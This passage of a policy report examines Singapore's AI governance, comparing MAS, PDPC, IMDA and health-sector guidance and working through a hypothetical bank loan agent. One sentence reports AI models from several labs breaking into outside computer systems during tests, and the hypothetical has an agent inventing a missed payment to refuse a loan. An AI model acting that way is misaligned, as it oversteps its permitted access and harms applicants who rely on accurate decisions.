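The government will act if existing measures are inadequate and it can design a suitable response. The ministry's example was a law against manipulated content depicting candidates during elections. The use was specific, the harm was serious, and lawmakers could define what to ban. The ministry gave no thresholds, so the factors are more useful for explaining past decisions than for predicting future ones. In finance, they probably count against a new law because MAS already supervises the firms and can issue binding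 notices.

In its reply, the ministry also said that sectoral guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for future policy. This suggests that guidance can serve as a trial run for firmer rules. The ministry cited MAS's proposed guidelines on AI risk and the health ministry's guidelines as examples.

### Health as a second case

The Ministry of Health has taken much the same approach as MAS. It helped write the AI in Healthcare Guidelines and updated them in 2026 with the Health Sciences Authority, which regulates medical products. The health minister, Ong Ye Kung, sits on the National AI Council, and healthcare has its own National AI Mission. Like MAS, the ministry regulates a field where mistakes can do serious harm, and it already knows the firms.

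The health guidelines address both developers and users of AI, whereas MAS wrote the FEAT principles for financial firms. The Health Sciences Authority also regulates software that counts as a medical device, so a developer may need its approval before selling a diagnostic tool. MAS has no comparable approval process for AI products sold to banks.

In the May 2026 update, the government mentions regulators' own AI guidance in only two sectors, finance and health. It mentions none for the other two mission sectors, advanced manufacturing and connectivity. MDDI (2025) had also mentioned guidelines for the legal sector.

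### Voluntary rules and uneven protection

This pattern leaves people with uneven protection. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a woman a loan and a property company's system rejects her as a tenant. MAS expects the bank to explain the decision if she asks. The PDPA covers the property company's use of her data, and PDPC encourages the company to explain its decision. But PDPC does not supervise the company's use of AI as MAS supervises a bank's.

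Members of Parliament from both sides have pressed the government on voluntary AI rules. In May 2024 Razwana Begum Abdul Rahim, a nominated member, asked whether version 2.0 of the strategy required providers to assess risks before releasing AI products. In reply, MCI (2024) pointed to the voluntary Model Framework. In February 2026 Cai Yinzhou asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with that framework, and MDDI (2026) answered that testing standards were still developing.

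On 6 May 2026, Sylvia Lim of the opposition asked what would trigger a change from the voluntary framework for agentic AI to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) named no trigger. It said that uses and safeguards were still evolving and that it would monitor them with sectoral regulators. In July, Yeo also asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as decisions about jobs. The ministry cited the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, which requires fair and merit-based employment practices, but did not say whether it would require oversight. When Cai asked in August about mandatory rules for high-consequence uses, MDDI (2026) referred him to the July reply.

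The health authorities, like MAS, can press all the organisations they regulate to adopt safeguards, which eases the Non-Profit Working Group on AI's worry about rivals who skip voluntary measures. The government's reply to Yeo does not address that worry in sectors without a strong regulator. Waiting for evidence that existing measures have failed is also harder in those sectors, because no supervisor routinely collects it.

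Ministers sounded more willing to add safeguards in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Teo wrote on 17 September that AI would eventually need arrangements like those in civil aviation (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Aviation has thousands of standards and regulations, many of them binding, so the comparison went further than the replies to Parliament had. By 6 October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026), but it had not announced a general AI law.

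Both lines of work now have to deal with AI agents. On 4 November Tin called for a debate on national digital identity infrastructure. Jasmin Lau, Senior Minister of State at MDDI, replied that the government was developing safeguards and standards for AI agents with industry, regulators and international partners, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). Two weeks later, Gan said the finance mission would examine common approaches to agents' identity, authority and accountability. An agent that shops for a customer and pays from a bank account would come under both efforts, and it is not yet clear which agency would set the standard for identifying it.

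## Three sets of rules for one bank, November 2025 to December 2026

By the end of 2026, three agencies had issued guidance relevant to a bank in Singapore that wanted to use an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. IMDA had published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January and updated it in May. PDPC had issued advisory guidelines on personal data in AI systems in 2024 and added guidelines on generative AI in July 2026. The agencies' guidance covers many of the same risks, but only PDPC's explains a law the bank must obey.

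### What MAS expects

MAS consulted on draft guidelines for AI risk management from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. The final guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert regulatory tracker. As formal guidelines, they rank above the FEAT principles.

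Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a summary of the draft, lists four areas: oversight, risk management systems, life cycle controls, and capability and capacity.

The board and senior management are responsible for oversight. They set the firm's appetite for AI risk and its policies for managing that risk, according to *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026). In the consultation, MAS also proposed that firms with material overall exposure to AI set up a dedicated committee drawn from several functions.

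Under the risk management systems in the draft, a firm first agrees on what counts as AI and looks for it in every part of the business. It then records all its uses of AI in an inventory and keeps the inventory up to date. Finally, it assesses how much each use matters, based on its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. A tool that tidies up meeting notes would presumably score low on impact and reliance, while a model that sets credit limits would score high on both.

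Life cycle controls cover the choice of data and model, testing and review before launch, and monitoring afterwards. A firm applies them in proportion to the risk. The draft mentioned "kill switches" for disabling a system and "compensatory testing" for cases where a supplier has disclosed too little about its product.

Firms that have not integrated AI into their business would need only basic policies, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. Branches and subsidiaries of foreign firms could use their parents' risk frameworks.

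MAS kept the main elements in the final version. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the key expectations as clear accountability for oversight, management of AI risks across the life cycle and of risks from third-party AI, and measures proportionate to risk.

### When the guidelines take effect

Firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, as Tan reports. Some reports give only the first date as the start date, but both are correct. Digital Policy Alert matches the first date to oversight and risk management systems, and the second to life cycle controls and capability.

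A bank should therefore have its inventory a year before it needs the full set of controls, assuming MAS kept the inventory among the risk management systems, as in the draft. The order is sensible because a bank cannot decide how tightly to control a system it has not found and rated. But a bank could run a high-risk lending system until late 2028 without the controls MAS considers appropriate. The FEAT principles and MAS's existing technology risk rules apply in the meantime.

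### What the industry wanted changed

The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), a trade body with about 150 members, supported the general approach but asked for many changes. Most of its objections concern breadth, definitions and duplication (ASIFMA, 2026).

ASIFMA's main worry about the draft's breadth was suppliers. The draft covered AI that a bank buys and AI that a supplier uses to deliver some other service. Most suppliers will soon use AI somewhere, so a bank might have to assess nearly all of them. ASIFMA wanted MAS to cover only the AI that a bank buys. It also wanted lighter treatment and shorter inventory entries for low-impact internal tools, such as IT helpdesk bots.

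The practical objection is a good one, since a bank can't test a model that runs inside a supplier's own systems. But ASIFMA's proposed limit would create a loophole, because a bank could buy finished credit assessments from an outside company, instead of the model that produces them, and argue that the AI was the supplier's responsibility. MAS appears to have kept the wider scope. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are accountable for AI used in the services delivered, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide.

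ASIFMA complained that MAS used "model", "system" and "use case" interchangeably. The distinction matters because the same model can be harmless in one use and risky in another. ASIFMA also asked what "protected attributes" means in Singapore, when a supplier's disclosure counts as inadequate, and whether a bank must list agents separately if they run on the same system. PwC had made a similar complaint about the FEAT principles in 2018.

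The duplication argument concerned MAS's own rules more than IMDA's. Under MAS's outsourcing guidelines, banks already rate a supplier by what would happen if it failed. A separate AI test could give the same contract a second rating under different criteria. ASIFMA also saw no need for a new AI committee where an existing risk committee could do the work, and it asked MAS to accept global or regional committees.

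Most ASIFMA members also opposed using complexity as a main measure of risk, because a simple model can seriously harm clients while a complicated internal tool does little harm. That is a reason not to use complexity alone, and the draft did not do so. Complexity is still useful for assessing risk, because mistakes are harder to find in a system that nobody can follow.

MAS's clearest change was to the timetable. The draft gave firms 12 months for everything, and the final version gives them 24 for life cycle controls and capability. ASIFMA had accepted 12 months if MAS supplied checklists and templates, but it had also suggested phasing in the inventory, life cycle management and third-party governance. The final version allows an extra year for life cycle management, though apparently not for the inventory. According to Tan, MAS has said that respondents expressed "strong support" for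 a principles-based and risk-proportionate approach, but this does not show whether ASIFMA's request led to the longer timetable.

ASIFMA addressed its objections to Alan Lim, who now also runs the Future of Finance Institute on an interim basis. Because he took part in the consultation, MAS's two roles overlap more than the title of his office suggests.

### References to the national frameworks

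MAS addressed the national frameworks in a footnote to the consultation's introduction, writing that the proposed guidelines "complement" the FEAT principles, IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework and the work of the AI Verify Foundation. The footnote does not name PDPC. "Complement" implies that a bank can use all of these together, but not that following one would count towards meeting another.

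The two lines of work overlap most clearly on customer data. *Singapore proposes AI oversight, risk management guidelines for financial sector* (Siew, 2025) reports that MAS identified the leakage of customer data to third-party generative AI tools as a risk in its consultation. ASIFMA asked MAS whether banks need explicit consent from the people concerned before using their data to train third-party models, and how the answer would fit with a 2024 MAS paper on data governance. But consent for the use of personal data is mainly a matter for PDPC.

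### PDPC on training data

Under the PDPA, a company normally tells people why it wants to use their data and gets their consent. PDPC's advisory guidelines of March 2024, on AI systems that make recommendations or decisions, explain when a company can train a system without asking again. The most useful exception for a bank covers business improvement. A company can use personal data that it already holds to improve its services or make its operations more efficient, subject to two conditions:

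- It could not reasonably achieve the purpose with data that does not identify people.
- A reasonable person would consider the use appropriate in the circumstances.

The July 2026 guidelines on generative AI set clearer boundaries on which personal information companies can use and how they tell users about it, according to *Singapore introduces generative AI guidelines on use of personal data, chatbots* (Thirunagaran, 2026). PDPC divides the duties among model providers, the companies that make the models; system providers, the companies that build products around them; and deployers, the organisations that use those products.

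A bank that only uses a chatbot is a deployer, but one that tunes the chatbot's model on its own records also does some of a model provider's work, so it should probably expect duties from both roles. It should also check the 2026 guidelines before relying on the business improvement exception, because PDPC wrote the 2024 advice with systems such as credit-scoring models in mind. Those models return a number, whereas a generative model can repeat details from its training data to a stranger.

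### Two approaches to agents

IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is for organisations in any sector. Its advice falls into four areas:

- assessing the risks in advance and limiting what the agent can do
- making people meaningfully accountable for it
- using technical controls, including tests before launch and monitoring afterwards
- helping the people who use the agent to do so responsibly

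The first area is the most specific to agents. An ordinary model produces an answer, while an agent can also send an email, change a record or move money. IMDA therefore advises organisations to restrict the tools and data an agent can reach, and to choose points at which a person must approve the next step. Irreversible actions are an obvious place to require approval.

MAS began its own work with the industry a few months later, in March 2026, when it planned a workgroup of MindForge consortium members and other experts under its BuildFin.ai programme, partly to develop frameworks for agentic AI, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. Lim's *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (2026) reports that MAS proposed a framework of safeguards in July. Agents used in wealth management and client engagement could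 face more safety checks before they carry out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026). Firms often use such agents to review documents, write structured assessments and personalise information for customers.

IMDA and MAS both want checks before an agent acts. IMDA's advice is general enough for an online shop or a hospital to use, and each organisation decides where to put its checkpoints. MAS and the industry are working from particular financial tasks, so they could eventually say which steps in giving investment advice need a check. IMDA's framework is also more settled. Tan reports that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what additional guidance for agentic AI would be useful, so it has not yet decided how far to go beyond the October guidelines.

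ASIFMA had already told MAS that the draft acknowledged agents but still seemed to rest on assumptions from traditional machine learning. It asked for guidance on systems in which several agents work together, including how to measure each agent's risk and how an error can grow as it passes from one agent to the next. One agent might misread a payslip, a second might calculate the wrong income from it, and a third might refuse the loan, even though the second and third did their work correctly.

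### An agent that decides on loans

In this hypothetical case, a bank buys a generative AI agent in January 2027 from a software company, which hosts it. The agent reads payslips and credit reports and asks applicants for missing documents. It approves or refuses loans below S$10,000 by itself and makes recommendations to staff on larger ones. The bank tunes the agent's model on 40,000 past loan files.

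| Duty | Who set it | Does it bind the bank? | Who acts on a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have consent or a valid exception for tuning on customer records | Parliament, in the PDPA, with advice from PDPC | Yes | PDPC, which can issue directions and fines |
| Keep customer information confidential when a vendor handles it | Parliament, in the Banking Act | Yes | MAS and prosecutors |
| Answer for a model bought from outside | MAS, in the FEAT principles and the 2026 guidelines | No | MAS, as supervisor |
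| Explain a refusal on request and offer a review | MAS, in the FEAT principles | No | MAS, as supervisor |
| List the agent in an inventory and rate its risk | MAS, in the 2026 guidelines | No, but MAS expects it from October 2027 | MAS, as supervisor |
| Test, review and monitor the agent | MAS, in the 2026 guidelines | No, but MAS expects it by October 2028 | MAS, as supervisor |
| Limit the agent's powers and choose points for human approval | IMDA, in the agentic AI framework | No | Nobody, unless MAS raises it |

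The bank's first legal problem is the loan files. The Banking Act permits some disclosures to companies that perform outsourced work for a bank, and where it does, it prevails over the PDPA's consent rule. That settles whether the bank may send the files to the software company, but using them to tune the model is a separate act, and whether that is allowed remains open.

The bank could try to rely on the business improvement exception for the tuning, because faster loan processing makes its operations more efficient. It would need to show why anonymised or synthetic files would not have worked. The argument becomes much weaker if the software company keeps the tuned model and sells it to other banks, because the tuning then improves someone else's business.

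The risk rating is easier to determine. The impact is high because a refusal can do real damage to an applicant. The bank also relies heavily on the agent for small loans, because nobody checks those decisions. According to ASIFMA, the draft classed all agents as complex. All three dimensions indicate high risk here, so the dispute over complexity would not change the rating. It would matter more for an agent that sorts the bank's internal post.

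Suppose the agent invents a missed payment and refuses an applicant because of it. The applicant can ask for the explanation and review that the FEAT principles call for, and MAS can press a bank that does not provide them. The PDPA also requires a company to make a reasonable effort to ensure that the personal data it collects is accurate if it is likely to use the data in a decision about someone. It is less clear whether this duty covers information the agent made up, because the bank never collected it. PDPC could resolve this with an example in its guidelines.

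### Where the rules overlap

Two binding duties to report incidents could apply to a data leak, but they have different triggers. Suppose the agent reveals the payslips of 600 customers to other applicants. The PDPA requires the bank to notify PDPC within three days of concluding that a breach is notifiable, which includes any breach affecting at least 500 people. MAS's notice on technology risk requires the bank to report an IT incident within an hour, but only if the incident has a severe and widespread effect on the bank's operations or a material effect on its service to customers. The bank would have to report the leak to PDPC, but perhaps not to MAS under that notice if its services kept running. If the agent instead stopped working for a day, the bank might have to report to MAS but not to PDPC.

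The agencies also measure risk differently. Under PDPC's Model Framework, a company rates the probability and severity of harm. The draft MAS guidelines used impact, complexity and reliance, with no separate rating for probability. If tests showed that the loan agent very rarely made mistakes, the bank might place it in a lower-risk part of PDPC's grid while still giving it MAS's highest rating. The bank could record all five factors in one assessment, but it would be wise to base its controls on MAS's rating, because MAS supervises it.

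MAS and PDPC also treat the software company differently. MAS holds the bank accountable for third-party AI, while PDPC divides its data duties among the companies involved. The two positions are compatible because the bank can answer to MAS for the whole loan service while the software company has its own duties under the PDPA. ASIFMA had wanted something closer to PDPC's approach, with outside providers accountable for the parts they control and an industry dialogue on how to divide the work. Until MAS adopts such a division, banks and insurers have to negotiate it by contract, which is difficult for a small insurer buying from one of the largest AI companies.

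### What the rules leave open

The applicant still has no general legal right to know why the agent refused her or to have a person reconsider the decision. Under the PDPA, she can ask the bank what personal data it holds about her and how it has used that data over the past year. The answer might help her find the invented payment, but it would not show how much the payment counted in the decision.

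How closely a person must supervise a lending agent is also undecided. IMDA recommends checkpoints but lets the bank choose them, so the bank could let its agent decide every loan below S$10,000 and still say it had followed the framework. The framework gives no basis for choosing S$10,000 over S$1,000 or S$50,000. MAS could set clearer expectations after its 2027 consultation, and it can compare the limits that different banks choose.

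No agency supervises the software company's model itself. If the model treats some groups of applicants unfairly because of how the company trained it, PDPC can act only where the company has broken the PDPA. MAS can require the bank to fix the problem or stop using the agent, but it has no authority over companies outside finance that use the same model.
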